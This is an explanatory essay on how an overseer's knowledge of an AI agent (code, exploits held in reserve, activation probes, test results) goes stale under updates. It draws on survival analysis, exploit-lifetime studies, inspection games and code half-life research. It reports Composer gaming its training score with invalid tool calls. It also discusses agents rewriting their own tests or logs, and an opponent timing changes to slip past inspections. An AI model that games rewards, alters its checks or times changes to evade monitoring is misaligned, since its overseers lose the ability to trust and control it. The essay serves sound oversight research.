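# How fast detailed knowledge of a system goes out of date as the system changes

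## What an overseer knows, and what can change

People who run a computer system usually know things about it that outsiders do not, such as how its makers built it, where it is weak, and how it behaves under test. In AI safety, an overseer is any person or tool responsible for watching an AI system and limiting what it can do. Overseers may rely on insider knowledge for containment, which means keeping the system within set limits on what it can reach and affect. But this knowledge describes the system as it was when someone examined it, and it goes stale when it no longer holds or works on the current version. Nobody has directly measured how fast an overseer's knowledge of an AI system goes stale. Researchers have measured parts of the question, such as how quickly programmers replace code, how long software flaws last, and whether attacks and monitoring tools built for one version of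 a model work on the next.

Suppose a team oversees an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and edit files by itself. The team has mapped the agent's code and found a weakness it could use to halt the agent if the ordinary stop command failed, such as a malformed file name that crashes the program. It has also fitted a probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as harmful intent from the numbers inside the model as it works. If the developers then update the agent forty times, the team needs to know which parts of its knowledge still hold.

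Forty updates could take little more than eight days at the pace described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The software company Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments a language model handles) from real sessions, turns users' responses into a score, adjusts the model to raise that score, tests it for regressions and releases the result. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

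Composer learned some habits this way that surprised its makers. They had been discarding training examples that contained an invalid tool call, and the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The engineers corrected both habits, but no description of the agent's code would have revealed them.

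### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while people use the model. When a prompt comes in, the computer uses the weights to process it layer by layer through multiplication and addition. The intermediate results, called activations, are specific to that run of the model on that input. If the weights change, the same prompt produces different activations.

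That is awkward for anyone who has fitted a probe. Write a(x) for the list of activations that prompt x produces at some chosen layer. The usual linear probe gives the prompt a score

s(x) = w · a(x) + b

and raises an alarm when s(x) reaches a threshold T. People obtain w and b by training on labelled examples, harmful prompts and harmless ones for instance, and then leave them alone. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, calls deployed models "moving targets" and puts the problem in just this form: train the probe on the activations of a model M, freeze it, and apply it to the activations of the updated model M′. The probe's own numbers are the same as before. Whether they still mean anything depends on how far the activations have moved.

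Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further, usually on far fewer examples than the original training used. LoRA, a common form that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of additional ones beside them. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer resources to run. It uses no new examples, but rounding shifts the weights slightly.

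### Kinds of knowledge

In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) divides what defenders have traditionally wanted to know about software into structural understanding (what the parts are and how they connect), behavioural understanding (what the system does under given conditions) and causal understanding (why a particular failure occurred). A finer division is more useful for studying how knowledge ages, because two facts about the same component can go out of date at very different rates.

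| Kind of knowledge | Example from the team's case | What tends to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact details | The memory address of a function, a line number, the one file name that causes the crash | Almost any edit or rebuild nearby |
| Known weaknesses | The code that handles file names never checks their length | A patch, or a rewrite of that code for unrelated reasons |
| Readings of activations | A probe score above T goes with harmful intent | A change to the weights |
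| Results of behavioural tests | The agent refused every dangerous request last month | A change to the weights, instructions, tools or surrounding software |
| General methods | How to search a program for crashes, how to fit a probe | A redesign so deep that the method has nothing to work on |
| Facts about what the system cannot alter | The agent holds no key to the server that can cut its power | A change of hardware, permissions or key-holders |

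The top two rows are easy to confuse. Suppose an update changes how the agent shortens file names, and the name the team used to crash it no longer works. The length check may still be missing, so someone who understands the weakness could construct a new name that crashes the agent, but anyone who had saved only the old name would no longer have one that works.

General methods look much more durable, and there is some direct evidence for this. Probe fitting still worked after updates that degraded the existing probes. When Duan fitted new probes to the updated models' activations, the new probes recovered most of the performance that the frozen ones had lost.

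Facts about things the system cannot alter should stay accurate longest, since updates to the agent do not change them. But this holds only while something prevents the agent from altering those things. Dykstra points out that a coding agent may rewrite the tests along with the code, and that an agent defending a network may alter the logging or the policy by which people judge it. An overseer who assumes the agent cannot alter the logs needs to have checked the agent's permissions recently.

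### Kinds of change

A patch is a small edit that repairs a fault, and it may remove only the weakness the team was counting on. Refactoring reorganises code without altering what the program does from the outside, so it can make a map of the code out of date while all the behavioural test results still hold. Fine-tuning can change how the agent behaves without changing any of the code.

How well a probe of a model's activations keeps working after an update depends heavily on the type of update. Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random prompt with the property above a random prompt without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), and counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop. Quantization caused a big drop in 1.9% of cases, compared with between 43% and 54% for the various forms of LoRA fine-tuning. An overseer therefore learns little from the number of updates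 without knowing what type they were.

Full retraining starts from fresh weights, so there is no particular reason for the new activations to line up with the old ones. If the new model's layers are a different size, the old probe cannot run on it.

Developers can also change the software around a model without changing the model itself, such as its standing instructions, its tools or the program that decides when to call it. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) showed experimentally that safety behaviour can shift when researchers build a scientific agent around a model, even if they leave its weights unchanged. It recommends repeating safety tests whenever the model, the instructions, the tools or the logic connecting them change. An overseer who checks only whether the weights are the same would miss changes to the other three.

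Self-modification is change that a system makes to its own code, weights or instructions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the changeable parts of such an agent into four groups: the model's parameters, its memory, its tools and skills, and its workflow. A note the agent saves to its own memory can alter what it does next week, and comparing versions of the code or weights would not reveal the note. For an overseer, self-modification differs from other changes mainly because there is no developer who made the edit and can explain it.

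Some knowledge goes out of date even when the system doesn't change. Dykstra's list of things that can invalidate a well-supported claim includes dependency updates and altered prompts, but also the discovery of a new attack technique. The claim "We know of no way out of this sandbox" depends on what the people looking have found as well as on the sandbox itself.

### Three ways knowledge fails

Knowledge can become false when the system changes. For example, "an overlong file name crashes the agent" stops being true once the developers add the missing length check.

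Knowledge of a system can also stay true but stop being usable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze the probe and threshold, and then swapped in updated versions of the underlying model. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. But the AUC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons, so the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before.

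If an update adds the same amount c to every score, the order of the scores does not change, but every harmless prompt that used to score between T − c and T now sets off the alarm. Scores can also shift down. In one of the comparisons, the flagging rate fell by at least half, which left the guardrail more permissive than its owners had set it to be. Real updates also change the spread of the scores, so correcting for c alone is not enough. Updates can do more serious damage by making the probe's ranking worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) notes that even then, the updated model may still encode a distinction between safe and unsafe that the old probe no longer detects reliably.

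Finally, the other side can learn what the overseer knows. The fact remains true and the method still works, for now, but their value depended on the opponent not knowing them. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson traces the warning against this kind of dependence to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote on security engineering in 1883. The other side might be a hostile outsider, or the agent itself if it can read the team's notes. The agent may not need the notes to exploit a gap. Composer's makers threw away examples with broken tool calls. Nobody told Composer this, but training rewarded behaviour that happened to take advantage of the gap, and the effect on the makers was much the same as if someone had leaked it.

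These problems need different repairs. A false belief requires a new investigation. An unusable one may need only recalibration. Shire and Kim returned the false-alarm rate to its target by resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts, with no new labels. Neither repair helps when a weakness has leaked, so the overseer has to find another weakness.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from attackers

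A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do what it should not. An exploit is a working method or program that uses one. Exploits are among the best-documented kinds of insider knowledge, and they are easier to test than most. There is no clear test of whether engineers understand a scheduler, for example, but an exploit either works on a new version of the software or does not. Researchers can therefore date when an exploit first worked and when it stopped working, and calculate how long exploits last.

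In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon (2017) studied 207 exploits and their vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, which a private research group had held. A security patch ended some of the flaws, refactoring ended others, and somebody shared others publicly. Ablon puts these in separate categories and warns that the labels "alive" and "dead" are misleading.

An overseer's position is more like an attacker's than it may look. The team that keeps in reserve a file name that crashes its own system is holding an exploit. Like an attacker, it wants to know whether the exploit will still work when it is needed.

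The likeness breaks down over how many things have to be true at once. Anderson makes the point with an invented example. A large product contains a million bugs, each of which a tester would hit on average once in a billion hours. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one bug. A defender with 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, an enormous haul, but only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the attacker's bug is not among them. (Anderson's own text gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take ten times the hours he grants the defender. The slip makes his case look weaker than it is.)

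Like an attacker, an overseeing team needs only one working weakness to halt the agent, but like a defender, it needs to know about every way out to keep the agent contained. Suppose each item of knowledge has a 98% chance of surviving each update, independently of the rest. A single item then has about a 45% chance of lasting forty updates. If the team holds three items and needs only one, its chance of still having what it needs is 83%. If it needs all three, the chance is 9%. The average lifetime of an exploit is therefore not enough to tell whether the team's knowledge is still adequate, because that also depends on what the knowledge is for. In practice failures cluster, since one rewrite can invalidate everything the team knew about a component, and this brings the two percentages closer together without making them equal.

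In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor argues that people overdraw the contrast between attackers, who need to be lucky only once, and defenders, who must always be perfect. Sandboxing can force an attacker to chain several flaws together, so the attacker also needs many things to go right. Monitoring makes the attack harder still, because a single slip may reveal the intruder. On this view, defenders are winning as long as breaking in unnoticed isn't worth it to the attacker. This seems right, and it is good news for an overseer with several independent alarms, only one of which has to go off. But Gaynor also grants that defenders give attackers an advantage when they overestimate their ability to detect intruders, and a stale probe leads them to do that.

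Software companies also look for exploits in order to stop them working, whereas developers who update an agent are not usually trying to make their overseers' knowledge obsolete, and those overseers can read the change log. This suggests that exploit lifetimes may understate how long an overseer's knowledge lasts, at least while the developers cooperate. An overseer of a system that rewrites itself might have neither advantage. Ablon cautions that her results generalise only to similar datasets, and an overseer's notes are not obviously similar.

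An attacker who regularly uses an exploit finds out that it has stopped working the first time it fails. The team is keeping its crashing file name for emergencies, so unless someone tries it on each new version, the team won't find out that it no longer works until someone needs it.

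## Measuring how knowledge expires

The team could try its crashing file name on every new version of the agent and record the day it no longer causes a crash. Doing the same for a few dozen other facts would let the team estimate how long each kind of knowledge lasts. It could use survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the methods for cancer research, where the event is usually a death or a relapse. For an overseer, the event is a piece of knowledge becoming invalid.

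The survival curve S(t) gives the share of facts still valid at time t after the team learned them. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a still-valid fact stops being valid. Suppose the team starts with 100 facts, 50 of them still hold after a year, and 5 of those fail in the following week. The survival curve drops by 5 percentage points that week, but the hazard rate is 10% a week, because only 50 facts were left to fail. The half-life is the time at which S(t) reaches 0.5.

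The curve starts at 1 only if every fact was right on the day the team began counting. Systematic reviews, which summarise all the research on a question, can already be out of date when published. Shojania and colleagues found that 7% of them showed signs of this, according to *PROTOCOL*, a plan for a study of publication delays. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that the median review stays current for just under three years in fields with heavy output. A team that takes a month to map a program that its developers edit daily should expect some stale entries in the finished map.

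### Facts that outlast the study

Some facts will still be valid when the team stops watching them. If the team follows five facts for 60 days, for example, it knows that any still valid at the end lasted at least 60 days, but not how much longer they would have lasted. Statisticians call such observations censored.

| Fact | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | Fails on day 10 |
| B | Still valid on day 20, when the team loses access to that component |
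| C | Fails on day 30 |
| D | Fails on day 50 |
| E | Still valid on day 60, when the study ends |

The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the survival curve by going through the failures in order. At each failure, the team multiplies its estimate of S by the fraction of facts then under observation that survive. On day 10, four of the five facts survive, so S falls to 4/5, or 0.80. On day 20, nothing fails and S stays the same, but B leaves observation, so three facts remain. On day 30, two of those three survive, so S falls to 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53. On day 50, one of the remaining two survives, and S falls to 0.27.

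S first drops below 0.5 on day 50, so the estimated half-life is 50 days. Leaving out B and E would give a median of 30 days, and so would pretending that they failed on the last day anyone saw them. (Five facts are far too few for a reliable estimate, of course.)

The method works only if the facts people stop tracking are no more likely to go out of date than the ones they keep tracking. This assumption fails in Clark and colleagues' example of patients who leave a trial because their condition is getting worse. It would also fail if an overseer stopped tracking a component because the developers were rewriting it too fast to follow. The facts most likely to go out of date would leave the sample before they did so, and the curve would overstate how long knowledge lasts.

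Infrequent testing causes a milder problem, because a team that tests once a month learns only the month in which a fact went out of date. Statisticians call this interval censoring and have methods for it, but the simple calculation above needs exact dates.

### The constant-hazard case

The simplest survival curve comes from a hazard rate λ that never changes. In each short stretch of time dt, a fraction λdt of the surviving facts fails, so dS/dt = −λS. Starting from S(0) = 1, this gives

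S(t) = exp(−λt)

and a half-life of ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ. A half-life of 30 days corresponds to a hazard of about 2.3% a day.

If the hazard is constant, a fact that has held for a year is exactly as likely to fail tomorrow as one the team learned this morning. This assumption can describe individual items well. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina studied how search engines can keep their stored copies of web pages up to date. They visited about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every 10 days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the exponential curve expected under a constant hazard.

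They could not check pages that change several times a day, because daily visits miss the details, or pages that hardly ever change, because four months is too short. Some pages may also change on a fixed timetable, which a constant hazard describes badly. The same is true of a software company that releases a new version on the first Tuesday of each month, since its overseers' knowledge is unlikely to go out of date on the Monday before and much more likely to the next day.

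### Why real curves bend

Measured survival curves often drop fast and then flatten out. In *The Secret Life of CVEs*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025) applied Kaplan-Meier estimation to 62,800 pairs, each a software project and a publicly listed vulnerability in it. The median time to a fix was 34 days, but 20% of the pairs were still unfixed after 150 days. If the daily chance of a fix had been constant, a 34-day median would have left only about 5% unfixed by then.

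The size of that gap is uncertain. Przymus and colleagues dated each fix by the last code change that mentioned the vulnerability. That change may have come after the real repair, which would make some lifetimes look too long. On the other hand, they left out every pair that took a year or more, over a third of the 97,700 they started with.

A mixture of fragile and durable items is enough to bend a curve in this way. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) gave the example of people released from prison in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*. The rate of reoffending falls with time since release, but this doesn't show that any individual becomes less likely to reoffend. There may be two groups, each with a constant hazard, and the high-risk group reoffends early and drops out of the count.

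Their numbers apply equally to an overseer. Suppose 80 of the team's 100 facts are fragile, like line numbers, with a hazard of 6% a day, and the other 20 are durable, with a hazard of 1% a day.

| Day | Fragile facts left | Durable facts left | Hazard of the whole set, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 5.0% |
| 20 | 24 | 16 | 4.0% |
| 50 | 4 | 12 | 2.2% |
| 75 | 1 | 9 | 1.4% |

The hazard of the whole set falls by more than two thirds, even though no single fact has become less likely to expire. A team that measured the hazard in the first few days and assumed it would stay at 5% would expect 8 facts to be left on day 50, but 16 would remain.

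This happens with real machines. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan 2000, reprinted from 1963), the pooled records of air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jets seemed to show a falling failure rate. Each aeroplane had a constant rate, but the rates differed between aeroplanes. The vulnerability data show signs of a similar mixture. The median fix time was 27 days for code in languages that manage memory automatically and 56 days for code in languages that don't. Still, no single feature that Przymus and colleagues tried predicted the fix time well, so most of the variation has other causes.

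An overseer who can't tell fragile facts from durable ones can use how long a fact has held as evidence of its durability. In the example, a randomly chosen fact has a 20% chance of being durable on day 0, but a 75% chance if it still holds on day 50. Facts that survive the early changes therefore tend to last, provided that later changes resemble the early ones. If a team's knowledge has survived fifty small patches, that is very little evidence of how well the knowledge would survive a complete rewrite.

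### Needing several facts at once

If a containment plan needs ten independent facts and each is 90% likely to be valid, the chance that all ten hold is

0.9^10 = 0.35

To be 90% sure of the whole plan, the team would have to be about 99% sure of each fact.

When facts go out of date independently, their hazard rates add up, so ten facts that each have a half-life of 30 days have a joint half-life of 3 days. A plan that depends on all ten can therefore fail even if the team is right about most of them.

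Because failures tend to cluster, 35% is probably too low. If the ten facts always failed together, the chance that all ten hold would be 90%. The chance for a real plan is probably somewhere in between, and the team could estimate it by checking how often its facts have failed on the same day.

The hazard of a set of backups changes with age. Vaupel and Yashin consider a pair of components with constant hazards of 10% and 5%. The pair's hazard starts at zero, since both components would have to fail at once. If the unit of time is a day, it passes 5% after about two weeks, and the pair is then more likely to fail on a given day than the better component would be alone. By then one component has probably failed unnoticed, and the survivor may be the worse one. The pair is still better than either component alone, but its early safety record is a poor guide to its later safety.

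### Counting changes instead of days

Time does not make a line number wrong. Edits do. It therefore often makes sense to measure the age of knowledge by the number of changes N since the team acquired it. If each change has a small chance p of ending a fact, the fact survives N changes with probability (1 − p)^N, which can also be written as

S = exp(−cN)

where c = −ln(1 − p), a number very close to p when p is small. With c = 0.01, the half-life is 0.693/0.01, or about 69 changes. At one change a day that is 69 days. At the five-hour cycle of Cursor's Composer it would be a little over two weeks.

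Now suppose the pace is speeding up. There is one change a day at the start, and the rate doubles every 30 days, so that it is 2^(t/30) changes a day on day t. Adding up the changes from day 0 to day t gives

N(t) = (30/ln 2) × (2^(t/30) − 1)

Half of the facts have failed when N(t) reaches 69.3. At that point 2^(t/30) = 2.60, so t = 30 × log₂(2.60), or about 41 days. The next halving takes 21 more days, and the one after that takes 14. A similar fact that the team learns on day 90, when the system is changing eight times a day, has a half-life of about 8 days.

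Acceleration also removes much of the benefit of durable knowledge. A fact ten times as durable, with c = 0.001, would have a half-life of 693 days at the steady pace but 123 days at the accelerating pace, which is only three times that of the ordinary fact.

A mixture of fragile and durable facts can hide acceleration in a system's changes, because the overall hazard rate may not rise. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, proved that pooled data can show a falling hazard even when the hazard of every item in the pool is rising exponentially. The 80 fragile and 20 durable facts come close to this if the 6% and 1% rates apply to each change and the pace of change doubles every 30 days. On day 45 the system is changing almost three times as fast as at the start, but the facts that are still accurate are going out of date at 3.8%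 a day, down from 5%, because nearly all the fragile ones are gone. An overseer who wants to know whether a system is speeding up should count the changes directly.

The formula treats all changes as equally damaging, which Duan's results for probes contradict. The remedy is to count each type of change separately, with its own c. Knowledge that can expire while the system stands still needs an ordinary time-based hazard as well. With k standing for the type of change, the fuller version is

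S = exp(−λt − c₁N₁ − c₂N₂ − …)

It still doesn't account for the way undoing a change can make a stale fact true again. A bigger difficulty is that the overseer has to know how many changes there were. Developers' records include this number for ordinary software, but a system that edits itself may leave no such record.

### How fresh regular inspection keeps knowledge

So far the team has learned its facts once and watched them decay. In practice it can go back and look again. Cho and Garcia-Molina define the freshness of a collection as the share of its items that match the real thing at a given moment. Right after an inspection an item's expected freshness is 1, and after a time t without another inspection it is exp(−λt). If inspections come every T days, the average over the whole interval is

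(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ exp(−λt) dt = (1 − exp(−λT))/(λT)

| Half-life of the facts | Inspection every 7 days | Inspection every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 92% | 72% |
| 3 days | 50% | 14% |

If the team inspects as often as the facts change on average, 63% of its knowledge stays fresh. To keep 80% fresh, it must inspect about twice as often as the facts change, or roughly once every two thirds of a half-life. Inspecting at regular intervals also keeps more knowledge fresh than inspecting at random moments, which keeps only 50% fresh when the two rates are equal.

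These figures are averages over a cycle in which freshness falls between inspections. With a half-life and an inspection interval of 30 days each, freshness averages 72% but falls to about 50% by the day before an inspection. The formula assumes that an inspection takes no time, finds every stale fact and replaces it at once.

Cho and Garcia-Molina's most surprising result is that, when inspections are limited, it can be best never to inspect the item that changes fastest. In one example, five items change one, two, three, four and five times a day respectively, and there is time for only five inspections a day. The highest average freshness comes from inspecting each of the first four items between 1.1 and 1.4 times a day and never inspecting the fifth, which changes so quickly that the result of an inspection is almost immediately out of date.

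That advice is right for a search engine, where the goal is to keep most pages current, but it can ruin an overseer's plan that needs all five facts, since one of them will nearly always be wrong. The overseer would do better to redesign the plan so that it doesn't depend on the fastest-changing fact.

### When an opponent chooses the moment

Unlike a web page, an opponent can time changes to make the overseer's knowledge wrong, and the constant-hazard formulas then no longer apply. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses this kind of contest as a game.

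Two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can seize it at any moment, at a fixed cost. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who held the resource only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time it holds the resource, minus the cost of its moves. In the overseer's version, the resource is accurate knowledge of the system. The overseer moves by re-examining the system, and the opponent moves by changing it. Van Dijk and colleagues give a similar example, in which a customer audits a cloud company that may quietly shift files to worse storage than it promised.

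Suppose first that the overseer and the opponent each act at regular intervals, and neither knows where the other is in its cycle. If the overseer inspects every 10 days and the opponent makes a change every 20 days, half of the intervals between inspections contain a change, on average midway through. The overseer's knowledge is therefore out of date for an average of 5 days in every 20, or a quarter of the time.

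If the opponent can learn when the last inspection took place, a regular schedule is the worst choice, because the opponent can make its change right after each inspection. An overseer who inspects every Monday morning would then have out-of-date knowledge from about midday on Monday until the next inspection.

The answer is to inspect at random times with a constant hazard, so that the time since the last inspection gives no clue about the next. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the opponent can then do no better than to make changes at regular intervals of some length δ, or to give up. If λ now stands for the rate of inspections, the overseer's knowledge is stale for a share of the time equal to

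(1 − exp(−λδ))/(λδ)

This is the inspection formula with the roles reversed, since here the changes are regular and the inspections random. At equal rates, the overseer's knowledge is stale 63% of the time, compared with 50% when both sides keep to regular schedules that the other hasn't learned. Random timing therefore leaves the overseer's knowledge stale more often, but it protects against an opponent who is watching. In simulations, the defender did better still by waiting a fixed time after each move before starting to move at random. When moves cost the attacker twice as much as the defender, this raised the defender's score from 0.50 to 0.72.

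Frequent inspection can also deter the opponent from making any changes. Suppose a change takes so much effort that it is worthwhile only if it gives the opponent more than 10 days of stale oversight. If random inspections come every 10 days or more often on average, no schedule of changes is worthwhile. But this works only when changes take a lot of effort. A system that gets new weights every few hours in the normal course of business makes its overseer's knowledge stale with no extra effort.

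The game is also cruder than real oversight because one move captures everything. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends it to several resources. *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) adds learning, which brings the game much closer to the overseer's problem. The attacker takes a random amount of time to break in, but after one success it knows the system and tends to get in faster. The defender can take the resource back or "morph" the system, which also erases what the attacker has learned but usually means a larger deduction from the defender's payoff.

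An overseer facing a system that changes to escape control is in the position of that attacker. Jones and colleagues found that when the defender wants to make the attacker give up, a small shift in circumstances can move the best amount of morphing from none to the maximum. If the same holds for oversight, deliberate change could start fast even after a long quiet period. They caution that the game would need calibration against real scenarios and data before practical use. In *Adaptive Learning Theory* (2016), Vineyard, Parekh and colleagues use the same game to study when to retrain a machine-learning model, a question much like when an overseer should refit a probe.

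## How quickly knowledge of a codebase fades

Suppose an engineer on the overseeing team studies the part of the agent's code that handles file names until she knows it well. A year later, her knowledge may be wrong because the developers have rewritten that code, or she may have forgotten it. Forgetting and code changes happen independently and need different remedies. Rereading her old notes will help if she has forgotten, but if the code has changed, it will only make her more confident in outdated information.

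### How long lines of code last

Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia (2021), in *Software evolution*, measured how long lines of code last in 89 open-source projects. Each project had at least ten years of history, with changes in at least 85% of weeks. A program recorded when each line appeared and when somebody deleted or altered it, ignoring changes in spacing. It counted 290 million lines added and 207 million deleted or altered. Because many lines were still in place when the data ended, the researchers used the Kaplan-Meier method to estimate how long lines last.

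In the median project, half of the lines were gone after 2.37 years. For the middle half of projects, this took between 1.54 and 4.25 years. The sample excluded short-lived and very new projects, so these figures may overstate how long the code around a young AI agent lasts.

Young lines were more at risk than old ones in every project. Spinellis and colleagues tested this by fitting a Weibull curve,

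S(t) = exp(−λt^α)

which is the constant-hazard curve with one extra number, α. If α is 1, the hazard is constant, and if α is below 1, the hazard falls with age. The median α was 0.52. The table compares two projects that both have a half-life of 2.37 years, one with a constant hazard and one with this falling hazard.

| Time since the lines were new | Lines left, constant hazard | Lines left, α = 0.52 |
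|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | 89% |
| 1 year | 75% | 64% |
| 10 years | 5% | 23% |

The chance that a line changes could also fall with age because fragile lines get replaced first, leaving the durable ones. Either way, notes on code written last week need rechecking sooner than notes on code that has not changed in five years.

The half-life of code varies widely between projects. *The half-life of code & the ship of Theseus* (Bernhardsson, 2016) estimated half-lives for 27 well-known projects, ranging from 0.32 years for the web framework Angular to 6.6 years for the Linux kernel. Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, had a half-life of 0.59 years, the machine-learning library TensorFlow 1.08 and the web framework Django 3.38. The programmer Dan North has described a high-quality application with an even shorter half-life of six weeks, according to Chainline Newsletter's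 *The Half-Life of Code*.

Newer projects mostly had shorter half-lives, and Bernhardsson concluded that programmers now replace code faster than they used to. Part of the difference may come from his method, because he assumed a constant hazard and a project that began in 2014 had only young lines. Matching a constant hazard to the first year of the falling curve in the table gives a half-life of 1.6 years, while matching it to the first ten years gives 4.7. The length of the period measured can therefore produce a threefold difference without any change in how people program, but the gap between Angular and Linux is twentyfold.

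All these figures also depend on when a line counts as deleted. If a developer moves a function to another file, or renames a variable from "cnt" to "count", a plain comparison of the two versions shows every affected line as deleted. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) traced 32.5 million lines in 120 projects and matched deleted lines to their moved or edited successors. The median line lasted 1.3 years if moves and edits counted as deletions, and 3.0 years if they didn't. His checks suggest that the matching missed about a quarter of real deletions, so 3.0 is probably too high.

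Lines also tend to disappear together. Gurov found that 45% of line deaths came from the removal of a whole file. Among lines that arrived in one commit (a single recorded batch of changes) and later died, two thirds died together in one later commit. A team's knowledge of a module may therefore stay largely accurate for years until the whole module is removed, along with any weakness in it that the team was counting on. Gurov's models could barely predict which lines in a project would be removed this way. They did better at predicting small edits, which tended to be in code that developers had recently patched. So a team can guess which details to recheck soon, but it will get little warning that a whole module is about to be removed unless the developers announce it.

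Codebases also grow. On the curve in the table, 64% of lines are unchanged after a year. If the codebase has doubled in that time, those lines make up only 32% of it. The team's notes on those lines may all still be correct, but they now cover only about a third of the system.

### How fast developers forget

Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, asked open-source developers how well they still knew a file they had worked on. The developers answered without looking at the file, on a scale from 1 to 9 that stood for percentages. Krüger and colleagues then compared the 60 usable answers with the date of each person's last change to the file. They were testing a forgetting curve by the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus,

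R = exp(−t/s)

where R is the share of a memory left after t days and s is the strength of the memory. This is the constant-hazard curve again, with λ = 1/s.

The curve fitted the whole group badly, because many people who had worked on a file repeatedly still felt they knew it well months later. It fitted better for the 27 people who had committed to their file only once. Their median s was 65 days, so half of their knowledge was gone after 65 × 0.693, or about 45 days.

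Familiarity rose with the number of days a developer had committed changes to the file (a correlation of 0.67, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). It also rose with the share of the file the developer had written (0.55). But developers who said they kept track of other people's changes knew their files no better than those who didn't (0.04). That is discouraging for an overseer who hopes to keep up by reading the change log. Krüger and colleagues suggest that some developers may see notifications of changes without studying the code.

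These are self-ratings, and nobody tested the participants on the code. Krüger and colleagues also discarded answers from people who badly misjudged the file's length or the date of their last edit, which may have removed some of the most forgetful participants.

Taken at face value, a 45-day half-life for memory and a 2.37-year half-life for code mean that people forget code much faster than it changes. If forgetting and code change are independent and have constant hazard rates, the joint half-life is about 43 days, and forgetting would account for nearly all the loss. In an application like North's, the joint half-life would be about 22 days, and forgetting and code change would matter about equally. A team that keeps thorough notes can largely avoid the loss from forgetting, and its knowledge then goes out of date mainly at the rate the code changes.

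Some knowledge of a codebase is never written down, and Spinellis and colleagues point out that a line of code may remain after its author has left the project or forgotten the reason for it. They also found that developers who had been on a project longer tended to remove older lines (the median correlation was 0.42), and they suggest that changing old code that works may take experience. Another possible explanation is that very old lines exist only late in a project, when some developers have been there a long time. But if experience is the reason, old code could change more slowly after a project loses its main developers, because those who remain don't dare to edit it, and an overseer could easily mistake this for stability.

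New maintainers may also throw code away. Northeastern University's *Disappearing Code* (2018) describes a test harness whose maintainers replaced a large program with a script. It recommends always programming in pairs, though Mitch Wand objected in a comment that often nobody can guarantee both partners will still be around.

Comments and documentation have a different problem because they stay the same when the code changes. If a developer removes a length check but leaves the comment "length already checked" beside it, the program still runs and the tests may still pass. An old comment is therefore a bad sign if the code next to it has changed. Studies of line lifetimes provide little evidence of how often this happens. Gurov did not record comments, and Spinellis and colleagues blanked out the text of comments when they tracked individual words and symbols. A team can look for the problem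 in its own system by listing the comments that are older than the code they describe.

### Code that AI wrote

AI agents now write code for many of the same projects, and some people worry that developers soon have to replace it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested this on 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects, following each line until somebody changed it or until the end of 2025. By then, 28.0% of the agents' lines had changed, compared with 34.5% of the people's. These percentages give equal weight to every pull request (a proposed batch of changes). A few enormous pull requests supplied a large share of the lines, and when every line counted equally, the rates at which agents' and people's lines changed no longer differed significantly.

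Other researchers have found that agents' code lasts about as long as people's, or less. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same three researchers ran 88 versions of the analysis to see how much the method affected the results. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost no version showed their code changing sooner than people's. For Devin, a more independent agent, 15 of 22 versions that compared code across projects showed its code changing sooner when each line counted as separate evidence, but only 3 did when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Comparisons within projects showed no difference.

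So code written by an agent does not seem to go out of date much faster than code written by a person. The amount of code agents write may be a bigger problem. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers reported that agents produce code faster than people can understand it, in batches too large to review properly. Researchers call the resulting gap in understanding comprehension debt when it affects one person and cognitive debt when it affects a group, according to *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026).

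People may also know less about such code from the start. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and developers three short tasks. Each participant wrote one program alone, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The experimenter then put errors into all three programs and asked the participant to find them.

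| Who produced the code | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| The participant alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| The participant with a chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
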